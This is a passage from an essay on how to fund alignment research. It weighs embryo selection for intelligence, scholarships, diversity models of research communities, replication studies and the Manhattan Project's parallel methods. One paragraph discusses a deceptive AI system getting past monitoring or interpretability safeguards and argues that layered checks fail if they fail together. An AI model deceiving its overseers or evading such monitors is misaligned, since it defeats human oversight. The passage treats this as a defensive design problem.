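| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points, Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Gain in IQ points, recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
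| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.6 |

No genetic score available in 2014 could predict intelligence nearly that well. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen calculated that selecting among ten embryos could add at most 9 IQ points using common genetic variants, and about 3 using the best score of 2016. In 2019 a group of geneticists used theory, simulations and real data to estimate an average gain of about 2.5 points with the number of embryos a couple typically gets.

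Scores have improved since. The developers of a newer one tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Comparing siblings matters because unrelated people with different genes often also grew up in different homes. Within families, a score one standard deviation higher went with cognitive ability about 0.45 standard deviations higher, or nearly 7 IQ points, after the developers corrected for the unreliability of the short test. Scores vary only about 0.7 times as much among embryos from the same couple as among unrelated people, so the standard deviation of the embryos' predicted IQs is about 4.8 points.

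That correction is standard, but without it the gain from ten embryos falls from 7.4 points to about 6. The score also works less well outside the population it came from. Among American children, its effect was about a third smaller for African Americans and about two fifths smaller for East Asian Americans than for European Americans. The developers keep their method secret as part of a commercial product, so outsiders can't check how they built the score. One reviewer recommended rejecting their paper for that reason. Live Science (2026) reports that no agreed standard exists for when a score is accurate enough to use on embryos, and that companies face few requirements to disclose which studies their services rely on.

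No one has yet tested adults who were selected as embryos, so all of these gains are predictions. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that the differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest and did not support routine screening on its own. Scores for intelligence could do better, but they also lack long-term results.

A gain of 7 points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but across a population it would matter more at the extremes. If everyone's IQ rose by 7.4 points and the spread stayed the same, about seven times as many people would score above 160. If only one child in a hundred came from a selected embryo, the number above 160 would rise by only about 6 percent. Embryo selection would therefore have to be very widely used to raise intelligence broadly. Many people object to choosing children for their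 intelligence at all, partly because of the history of eugenics.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect over fifty years. They thought much larger changes were possible if scientists learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. This would allow iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009. A technician would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. This would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 IQ points. Producing the people Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would require something like this, and no child has yet been born by this method.

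### Talent that already exists

Countries could also make better use of the clever people they have. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule traced the careers of more than 2,000 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest makes it possible to compare talent across rich and poor countries because all the teenagers attempt the same problems. The scores measure something that matters for research, since each extra point out of 42 was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life.

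Contestants from low-income countries later published about 34 percent less mathematics than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and other mathematicians cited their work 56 percent less. Agarwal and Gaule calculated that if contestants from low-income countries had been as productive as those from high-income countries, the whole group would have published about 10 percent more.

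Some of the missing mathematicians may have done equally valuable work as engineers or doctors, in which case the world lost less than these figures suggest. But the study includes only teenagers whom somebody had already found and trained. A gifted child in a village without a mathematics teacher never gets an Olympiad score, and I suspect that most of the wasted talent is among such children. In a later survey of Olympiad medallists, Agarwal, Gaule and two colleagues found that cost was a major obstacle to studying abroad, which suggests that scholarships would recover some of the lost work quite cheaply.

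Ordinary schooling also helps. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies of over 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. Some of those studies used changes in the school-leaving age, which make similar children stay in school for different lengths of time, so the effect is unlikely to be just clever children staying longer. It is less clear whether school improves reasoning in general or only a set of skills that raise test scores. Even so, the IQ gain from a year of school compares well with the gain from choosing between two embryos.

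Benson-Tilsen's critics sometimes say that the world lacks judgement more than it lacks raw intelligence, and researchers have tested whether training can improve judgement. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments in which some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. They forecast world events 6 to 11 percent more accurately than the untrained volunteers. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge, 2019), business students played a training game about biases and worked on a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, without being told that the two were connected. Students who played the game first were 29 percent less likely to choose the worse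 option, which fitted their first impression. The training timetable determined who played first, so this was not a randomised trial.

These are good results for about an hour of training. But the forecasters answered questions that events soon settled, and the shuttle case had a better answer that students could find. Nobody has shown that such training helps people with a problem like alignment, where they may not discover a mistake until it is too late to fix.

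### Whether the children would grow up in time

The obvious objection to embryo selection is that, even if the method were perfect, a child selected today would need 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the effort is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years.

He doesn't think anyone should be confident that AGI will arrive soon. He thinks current AI systems get most of their ability from copying the products of human thought, so their rapid improvement is weaker evidence than it seems of when a machine will think well for itself. Many AI researchers would disagree. But his reply needs only a reasonable chance that AGI is slow to arrive, because in that case the programme's researchers could help, and starting it ten years late would delay them by ten years. He adds that even if the people who expect AGI soon are right about the most likely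 date, slow projects will get no funding if everyone in that group funds only quick ones.

Suppose that a large programme to raise human intelligence, begun now, would make no difference if AGI comes within 30 years, but would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points (an invented figure) if AGI takes longer. If *p* is the chance that AGI takes more than 30 years, the programme reduces the total risk by 5 × *p* points. That is 2.5 points if *p* is 50 percent, 1 point if it is 20 percent, and 0.2 points if it is 4 percent. If the same money spent on alignment research today would cut the risk by 1 point, the programme is the better choice only for people who put *p* above 20 percent.

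Many people find it easier to think about the chance of AGI in any one year, given that it hasn't happened yet. A steady 2 percent chance each year makes *p* about 55 percent, 5 percent makes it 21 percent, and 10 percent makes it only 4 percent. Someone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within seven years is assuming roughly 10 percent a year, and should put little money into embryos. The halt Yudkowsky and Soares want would raise *p*, so their plan for amplification depends heavily on the halt succeeding.

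Raising the intelligence of adults would be much better, because they could start work at once. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to do this if one existed. Without one, he doubts that working on adults would be faster. Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying millions of living people, whereas someone testing a brain implant or a gene therapy for adults must treat a volunteer and wait months or years to learn from a single case. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and they are harder to reach with surgery or drugs than a cell in a dish is with a needle.

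The timing objection is much weaker against the cheaper methods. A 17-year-old who wins an Olympiad medal this year could be doing research within ten years, and if the chance of AGI is 10 percent each year, there is a 35 percent chance that it will take longer than that to arrive. Someone who expects AGI soon could therefore reject embryo selection and still fund the medallist's scholarship.

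## The case for many differing research communities

Scholarships can bring more gifted people into research, but if every newcomer joins the approach that looks best, the field grows without becoming more varied. For this reason, several researchers at AGI-09 wanted funders to give modest grants to many groups. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of the same problem, and most of these models give some support to a field whose members disagree about method. The models cover variety of method but not the number of companies trying to build AGI.

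### Dividing a field between two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist, being rational, uses X-rays. They still haven't found the structure, because in Kitcher's story only the toy models could have revealed it.

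Each chemist made a sensible choice, but together they made a poor one. To find a better division, Kitcher gives each method a ceiling *p*, its chance of success if unlimited numbers of people worked on it. Extra workers bring the method closer to its ceiling, but each one adds less than the last. With *n* workers the chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. He also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that at most one of the two methods will succeed. If there are *N* workers in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

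*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

Suppose there are 100 chemists, the two methods have ceilings of 50 and 30 percent, and *k* is 0.05. If all 100 use the better method, they have just under a 50 percent chance of success. By the formula, 55 should use the better method and 45 the other, which raises the chance to about 74 percent. Moving those 45 chemists lowers the better method's chance of success by only about 3 percentage points and gives the other method a 27 percent chance.

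With only ten chemists, though, all ten should use the better method, and a very small field may likewise be right to concentrate on one approach. Dividing the workforce helps when there are plenty of people, when added effort quickly improves a method's chances, or when the methods are about equally promising.

In real life nobody assigns chemists to methods, so Kitcher asked what would lead them to divide between methods, and thought ambition might. If whoever finds the structure wins a prize, a chemist using a crowded method shares the chance of winning with many others, and may do better by moving to the neglected one. In the example above, selfish chemists would split about 66 to 34 between the two methods, with a 73 percent chance of success, almost as good as the best division.

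This doesn't always work, because some methods produce very little until enough people work on them. A lone chemist gains nothing by switching to such a method, so a large field can stay stuck on one approach. Kitcher's remedy is for a laboratory head to switch and take a dozen students along. A donor could have the same effect by paying for a whole team to try something unfashionable.

### Hong and Page's experiment

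Kitcher left out differences in talent, so his model can't show whether an employer should hire the most able applicants or a more varied group. Hong and Page (2004) compared the two in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

Each problem solver in their model has a perspective, which is a way of representing the possible solutions, and a heuristic, which is a rule for choosing which solutions to try next. If the problem is to design an efficient engine, the solver starts with one design, checks the others that its heuristic suggests, and switches whenever it finds a better one. It stops when the heuristic leads to no further improvement, which may be far from the best design. A solver with a different heuristic might be able to improve on that design, so a group gets stuck only where every member gets stuck.

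In a computer experiment, Hong and Page arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searched for high values using three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. A solver with steps of 1, 4 and 11 checks the point one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moving whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. There are 12 × 11 × 10, or 1,320, possible solvers. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value they reached from all possible starting points. They then compared a group of the top scorers with a group of the same size picked at random. The members of each group took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped.

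| Size of group | Longest possible step | Average score, best solvers | Average score, random solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The random groups did better because the top scorers were too alike. The top scorers tended to share the step lengths that suited that circle, so when one of them got stuck, the others usually couldn't help. In the larger groups, the top scorers were a little more varied, and their results came closer to the random group's.

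Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability", but their solvers differed very little in ability. In one typical run the best solver scored 87.3 by itself and the worst scored 84.3, so a solver picked at random was at most three points worse than the best. An employer whose applicants differ much more than that shouldn't expect the same result.

They also proved a theorem to explain the experiment. It has four main conditions:

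- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, a randomly drawn group will, for some group sizes, outperform a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a larger draw.

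### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Ten years later, the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that this theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. The error is that a solver can move between two equally good solutions without improving anything, so the third condition doesn't guarantee progress unless the theorem also rules out ties.

Thompson's charge that the theorem is trivial is more interesting. Suppose there are only six solvers, one for each face of a die. If we roll the die 50 times to pick a group of 50, the group will almost certainly include all six. If we instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the best 50 performers, they will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver. Identical copies all get stuck in the same places, so they do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares everybody working together, including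 the best solver, with the best solver working alone, and it would be strange if the whole group did worse. Thompson also pointed out that people don't behave like these copies, since ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) called Abigail Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. But a valid theorem can still have little to do with hiring. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues at length that the proof shows the conclusion follows from the conditions, but doesn't make it certain that a diverse group will do better in practice.

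The experiment has held up better. Thompson reproduced it, but she thought the random groups won because they were random, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve an algorithm. To test this, she built groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the typical random group.

The problem was the diversity measure, which compares two solvers position by position. It counts a solver with steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same three steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly outperformed the random groups. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the same conclusion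 at greater length. This is a good answer to Thompson, because random groups do well when their members try different things, as they usually do, and groups whose members are chosen to differ do even better.

### When experts do better

Grim and colleagues repeated the original comparison on 1,000 random circles, using groups of nine, and the random group beat the group of best solvers on 97.6 percent of them. But they doubted that the best solvers deserved to be called experts. Each point on the circle had its own random value, so success on one circle didn't carry over to the next, and the "best" solvers were really the luckiest. People usually expect expertise to carry over, so that someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars is also good at judging next year's.

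To model this, they set values at only some of the points and drew straight lines between them, so that neighbouring points had similar values. Once the points they set were more than about four places apart on average, the top performers narrowly beat the random groups. On these smoother circles, the same solvers kept doing well on new problems. Nearly all of them had a step of 1, for climbing the nearest slope, and most had a step of 12, for jumping over valleys.

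Diverse groups regained their advantage when the solvers had a wider range of steps to choose from. They also did better when all members searched at the same time and the group moved to the best point anyone had found. Groups that mixed top performers with random solvers did better in many respects than groups of either kind alone.

Whom a funder should support depends largely on whether success at one problem predicts success at the next. In alignment, nobody can yet test whether a researcher who is very good at making present-day chatbots behave would be good at doing the same for a superintelligence. That is a reason to fund some people besides those with the best records.

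It isn't a reason to ignore the records, and the simulations don't show how much ability a funder should give up for how much variety. Reijula and Kuorikoski, who also replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

### How much researchers should tell each other

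Real researchers also read each other's results, and this can make a varied field uniform within a few years. Zollman (2007) studied how this happens, using a model from economics. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes a version in which scientists choose between two actions, such as two treatments for the same disease. They know that treatment A works half the time, but at first they can't tell whether treatment B is slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each scientist begins with a random degree of confidence in B, uses whichever treatment seems better, and shares the results with certain colleagues. Everyone then revises their beliefs and chooses again.

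Only the scientists who use B learn anything new about it, so if they all give up on it, nobody discovers the mistake. This can easily happen when the two treatments are almost equally effective. If B works 51 percent of the time, a trial on 100 patients will still show fewer than 50 successes about 38 percent of the time.

When all the scientists in a field see each other's results, an early run of bad luck can persuade them all to drop an approach at once. If each scientist hears from only a few others, bad news spreads slowly, and somebody is probably still testing the approach when better results arrive. Zollman found that, in some contexts, communities were more reliable when their members knew less about each other's results, though they also took longer to reach the right answer.

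Some scientists have taken an interest in these models as practical advice. *The Next Generation Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration* (2023), a paper about how to organise a large group of astronomers, cites them in discussing how a collaboration could maintain several views for a while before settling on one.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor) showed that the advice depends on the model's settings. Sparse communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few scientists, small trials and little difference between the treatments. If B works 60 percent of the time instead of 51, a trial on 100 patients shows fewer than 50 successes only about 2 percent of the time. Misleading results are then so rare that limiting communication prevents little harm, and sharing everything gets the field to the right answer sooner. In the preprint,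 Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) went further and called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase that the abstract of the published version leaves out.

Alignment may well fall in the hard part of the range, since it has few researchers and its experiments are difficult to interpret. But secrecy has drawbacks that the model omits, because real researchers also learn methods from each other and hear about mistakes to avoid. A funder can get much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by letting everyone publish and paying a few people to keep testing ideas that most of the field has dropped. Zollman later found that scientists with strong initial beliefs could protect a community much as sparse communication does.

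Individual researchers can also keep considering alternative theories. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated scientists who each keep track of two theories of burning: that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that they take up oxygen. Half the scientists could observe only how much gas a burning object absorbed, and the other half only its change in weight, which in this simulated world fitted the oxygen theory.

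When the scientists told each other only what each theory would predict, those watching the gas favoured phlogiston and those watching the weight favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen. More communication helped here because one group had good evidence that the other couldn't see. In Zollman's model, communication hurts when the evidence that spreads is misleading. Researchers who want to use their disagreements well therefore need to know why they disagree, as well as which side each of them is on.

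### Independent checks on a fatal flaw

Disagreement about method is also useful after someone has proposed a solution. Suppose a team has a design for an aligned AGI with a flaw that would kill everyone, and each of five outside groups has a 30 percent chance of spotting it. If the groups work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If they all think alike, they catch and miss the same flaws, so the chance is 70 percent, the same as with a single group.

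Real groups fall in between. If they reason alike about half of all flaws and independently about the other half, five groups miss a fatal flaw about 43 percent of the time. Adding fifteen more groups of the same sort only reduces this to 35 percent. Funding a single group with a different way of looking for flaws could easily reduce it more.

Such groups are hard to find, because reviewers often studied at the same universities, read the same papers and run the same standard tests. They may also depend on the same few companies for money or access to the models.

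More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of five independent groups has a 10 percent chance of condemning a sound design, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will. Somebody has to decide which objections are correct, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to dismiss them all.

### A portfolio for alignment

No known method is sufficient to align a superintelligence, so many alignment researchers argue for trying several. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* called for a "portfolio approach" because the company didn't know how hard alignment would be and wanted research that would be useful however hard it proved to be. If alignment is easy, existing training methods may be nearly enough, and misuse by people is a larger worry. If it is hard but possible, extensive scientific work could decide the outcome. If it is practically impossible, the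 most valuable research would prove this in time for the world to halt development.

This goes further than Kitcher's argument, in which chemists agree on the problem but are unsure which method will solve it. Alignment researchers don't even agree on what the problem is, so two groups may need to study quite different things to cover the possibilities. Anthropic also builds frontier AI systems, and a portfolio that includes the easy case lets it keep doing so. Someone who thinks the third case is most likely would spend the money very differently.

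Other researchers want several methods because they expect each one to fail sometimes. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who led a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, argued that this research would not reliably reveal whether a system was deceiving people, but that it was still worth doing as one layer of protection among several. A company could train a system to behave well, monitor what it does, and examine its internal workings, in the hope that a deceptive system that got past one of these safeguards would be stopped by another.

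The arithmetic is the same as for the five reviewing groups, and it has the same weakness. In 2025, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they might fail, and pointed out that extra layers add no protection if they all fail under the same conditions. Nate Soares had made a harsher version of this objection in 2022, when he reviewed a number of prominent research plans and argued that nearly all of them avoided the hardest parts of the problem, which would mean that twenty such plans give little more protection than one.

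That is an argument for more unusual approaches, and some people have deliberately tried to produce them. In 2022 Adam Shimi started an incubator in London that paid newcomers for three months to develop their own research ideas instead of joining an existing programme.

But a small field can spread itself across too many approaches. Kitcher's second formula, for methods that need a critical mass, illustrates this. Suppose there are 100 researchers and dozens of promising approaches, each with at most a 1 percent chance of success and each needing 20 people to reach that maximum. Five full teams would together have a 5 percent chance of success. If the same 100 people formed fifty pairs, each pair would reach less than 3 percent of its maximum, and their combined chance would be about 1.4 percent, less than a third of what the five teams would have. More researchers would ease this problem,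 which is one way broad cultivation and varied research support each other.

### The cost of acting on a wrong answer

In these models, researchers can safely be wrong. Kitcher assumes that chemists can recognise a correct answer when they have one. For rival theories, he assumes that any theory that overcomes all its problems is true. He calls this assumption "very optimistic" and admits in a footnote that clever people can keep a false theory looking plausible. Hong and Page's solvers never move to a worse solution. In Zollman's model, a scientist who chooses the worse treatment just has slightly fewer successes.

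In all of these models, a field benefits when someone finds a good answer but suffers no extra harm when one group acts on a bad one. That assumption is reasonable for much of chemistry, where a wrong structure mostly wastes time. But a group that wrongly trusts its alignment method might switch on a superintelligence, and then, as Benson-Tilsen argued, there may be no second try. The case for variety is therefore strong for groups that propose alignment methods or look for flaws in them. It doesn't extend to letting each group decide for itself whether to launch an AGI, because each additional group with that power increases the chance that one will launch by mistake.

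## What the history of science shows about diversity and concentration

The models simulate scientists who search circles of random numbers or choose between two imaginary treatments. Researchers can check whether concentrated fields do worse in practice by using records of whom real scientists worked with, what they cited and which of their results held up.

### Whether published claims hold up

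A close-knit group of scientists can keep confirming its own mistakes. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this on 51,292 published claims that a certain drug makes a certain human gene more or less active. Repeating so many experiments would normally cost far too much, but the LINCS L1000 research programme had already used robots to measure how thousands of drugs affect gene activity, without regard to what anyone had published. Danchev and colleagues counted a claim as replicated if the robots' measurements showed an effect in the same direction as the claim.

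About 50 percent of the published claims would have matched by chance alone, and only 56 percent did. Claims supported by about seven papers matched at a rate roughly 45 percent above chance.

Danchev and colleagues then examined 2,493 claims that several papers supported and for which the robots had produced clear results. They called a community centralised if a few scientists had written most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. If 75 percent of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, for example, about 52 percent from the most centralised would. A claim supported by many papers, all from a centralised community, was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

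Papers with shared authors agreed 99 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for papers by separate teams. Someone who only counted the papers in favour of a claim would therefore trust the centralised communities more, even though they should trust them less.

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. If a claim is false, outsiders who fail to confirm it may not publish, which leaves a centralised community of its original supporters writing about it. The measure of success is also crude, since it checks only the direction of an effect and not its size.

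*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) distinguishes results that other scientists can merely repeat from more robust results that also hold up conceptually. Scientists who share methods and practical know-how may find it easy to repeat each other's results, including the wrong ones. Using robots avoids this common problem with replication, because the robots didn't belong to any of the communities whose claims they tested.

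"Centralised" here describes who wrote the papers, not how many organisations they worked for. One large laboratory could have several teams that check each other independently, and ten universities could all depend on the same professor. Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that people who work together repeatedly tend to get more done. A funder who breaks up such groups may get more reliable results but fewer of them.

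### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests a version of this claim using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Deaths are useful here because they remove a dominant person from a field at a time usually unrelated to how the field is doing. About 40 percent were sudden.

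Azoulay and colleagues divided the scientists' work into 3,076 narrow subfields and compared these with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison group. Papers by everyone else rose by about 9 percent. These people had always written most of the papers, so the total hardly changed.

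The newcomers' work was unusually good, if citations are a fair guide. The number of their papers in the most-cited 1 percent rose by about 38 percent. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield and worked on its central questions using ideas from elsewhere.

The stars apparently had not kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, since almost none of the stars sat on the panels that award US government health research money. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Outsiders also seemed to stay away when the star's collaborators were influential or the field was very close-knit, although most of these differences were too uncertain to rely on.

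This suggests to funders that money alone may not bring in people with different ideas if a famous researcher already dominates the subject. But the newcomers did not publish more in total. Their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere, and nobody knows how valuable those would have been, so Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether the stars' dominance did more harm than good. They also point out that a strong leader may help a young field by getting everyone to build on the same assumptions.

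Alignment is a young field, so that exception could matter. It is also unclear how far results from the life sciences apply to AI, where researchers often need very expensive computers. An outsider can usually test a new idea about yeast in an ordinary laboratory, but may need a company's permission to test one about frontier AI systems.

### Small teams and large teams

Funders must also choose between many small teams and a few large ones. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. It found that large teams mostly developed existing ideas, while small teams more often introduced ideas that replaced them.

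Their measure of this, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. If later papers cite a paper but ignore the older work it was based on, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably added to it. For any paper,

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only this paper, *B* is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and *R* is the number that cite only its references. The index runs from −1 for a paper that purely develops earlier work to 1 for one that completely replaces it. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, *D* is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

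The 2017 preprint of *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* found that papers by single authors were as likely as papers by teams of five to be among the most-cited 5 percent, but 72 percent more likely to be among the most disruptive 5 percent. Some of the difference in disruption arises because large teams study different subjects, such as particle physics. Nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and allowed for the subject.

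In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded that funders should act like venture capitalists and pay for many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. In the preprint, however, small teams that acknowledged money from large government funders were no more disruptive than large teams. Reviewers may choose safe proposals, or small teams may become cautious once they have committed to a plan. Either way, a funder that divides its budget among small teams may not get the unusual work it hoped for.

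The pattern also did not appear consistently in engineering and computing. Researchers in these fields publish much of their work at conferences, but Wu and colleagues' data on papers covered only journals, so their evidence is weakest for the subjects closest to AI.

Their main finding is now in dispute as well. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the finding comes mostly from how the index treats long reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example had cited one more source, which 100 other papers cite without citing the paper itself. *R* would rise from 20 to 120 and the index would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper's ideas would be the same. Large teams cite more references, so they tend to get lower scores.

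Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in single-author papers. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive. They also proposed a new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. In a sample of about 47 million papers, the average score on this measure rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure was also much better than the old index at distinguishing papers that won Nobel Prizes and other honours from ordinary ones.

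Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), a group that includes the first author of the original study, Lingfei Wu, replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point out that the new measure makes almost everything important look disruptive, because a rarely cited reference can hardly ever produce a low score. If 1,000 papers cite a new paper, and only 100 papers in total cite one of its references, at most 100 can cite both, and the score for that reference can't be lower than 0.8. Most papers cite many obscure sources, so their average scores are high.

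Their example is a 1995 paper that reported making an exotic state of matter from sodium atoms, soon after another team had made it from rubidium. The work contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it plainly extended the earlier discovery. The paper scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Lin and colleagues also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, papers with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be in the bottom 5 percent of the old index.

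The criticism of the new measure is convincing, and a measure that is good at spotting prizewinning papers may only be detecting fame. But the reply doesn't fully defend the original claim. Large teams can write more of the papers that strongly develop earlier work even if small teams are no better at disrupting it, and Lin and colleagues don't explain why equalising the reference lists reversed the original result. Until someone settles this, funders shouldn't use the disruption index as a reason to choose small teams. Danchev and colleagues' finding that independent groups get more reliable results is better evidence for variety.

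### One bomb project with several methods

People who want a single AGI project often mention the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. From 1942 one army officer, General Leslie Groves, controlled its money, factories and laboratories. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Groves could get almost anything he wanted. When copper for the project's giant magnets was scarce because of the war, the US Treasury lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver to use instead.

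But people who favor many approaches can also cite the Manhattan Project, because Groves and his advisers didn't know which method would work and paid for several at once. A bomb needs either plutonium, which is made in a reactor, or uranium that is mostly uranium-235, a form that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Uranium-235 behaves almost identically to the rest in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate it by a tiny difference in weight.

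In May 1942 the scientists in charge of the early work on the atomic bomb had five possible methods of making its fuel. Three separated out the lighter form of uranium, using centrifuges, magnets, or thousands of porous barriers that the lighter form passed through slightly faster. The other two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The scientists couldn't say which method was best, and they feared that Germany was ahead, so they recommended pursuing all five.

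The project dropped the centrifuges within months but built plants for magnets and barriers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at a cost of roughly $500 million each. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, cost another $390 million. The two Oak Ridge plants were supposed to be alternatives, and both had serious trouble. In 1944 Groves added a third method, which enriched uranium with heat. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing it for the US Navy, mostly outside the project, and Groves later regretted not having adopted it sooner. No single plant was enough, so workers enriched the uranium slightly with heat, then further with barriers, and finally with magnets.

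Varied methods also kept the plutonium from going to waste. The scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had planned to use a gun to fire one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè and his group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off far more stray neutrons than earlier samples. These neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. In July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave up the plutonium gun.

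A small group under Seth Neddermeyer had been studying a different design since 1943, although many colleagues doubted it would work. The design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it within weeks, and the project successfully tested it on 16 July 1945. Without this design, the $390 million plant at Hanford would have been making plutonium that nobody yet knew how to use. All of Los Alamos cost about $74 million, or 4 percent of the project's total cost, and Neddermeyer's early work cost only a tiny part of that.

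Someone in the field had kept working on an unpopular idea, as some researchers should according to the models. But the change was quick because one director could move hundreds of people to the new design. Five independent laboratories might have argued about it for months, or each might have kept its own design.

Differences of outlook also helped inside the project. The physicists designed the Hanford reactors with about 1,500 tubes for uranium. Engineers from the chemical company DuPont, who were used to things going wrong in factories, added about 500 more. When the first large reactor started up in September 1944, it kept shutting down because it produced xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The operators solved this by loading the extra tubes.

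Concentration had drawbacks too, especially secrecy. Groves wanted people to know only what their jobs required, so some workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium without understanding that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send scientists to explain the danger. Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had insisted on open discussion among the scientists, which probably helped them change designs quickly.

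The Manhattan Project supports combining one authority with several methods. But we can't tell from it how often this works, because it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation project also had government backing, and few people now cite it as a model.

### When several routes are worth paying for

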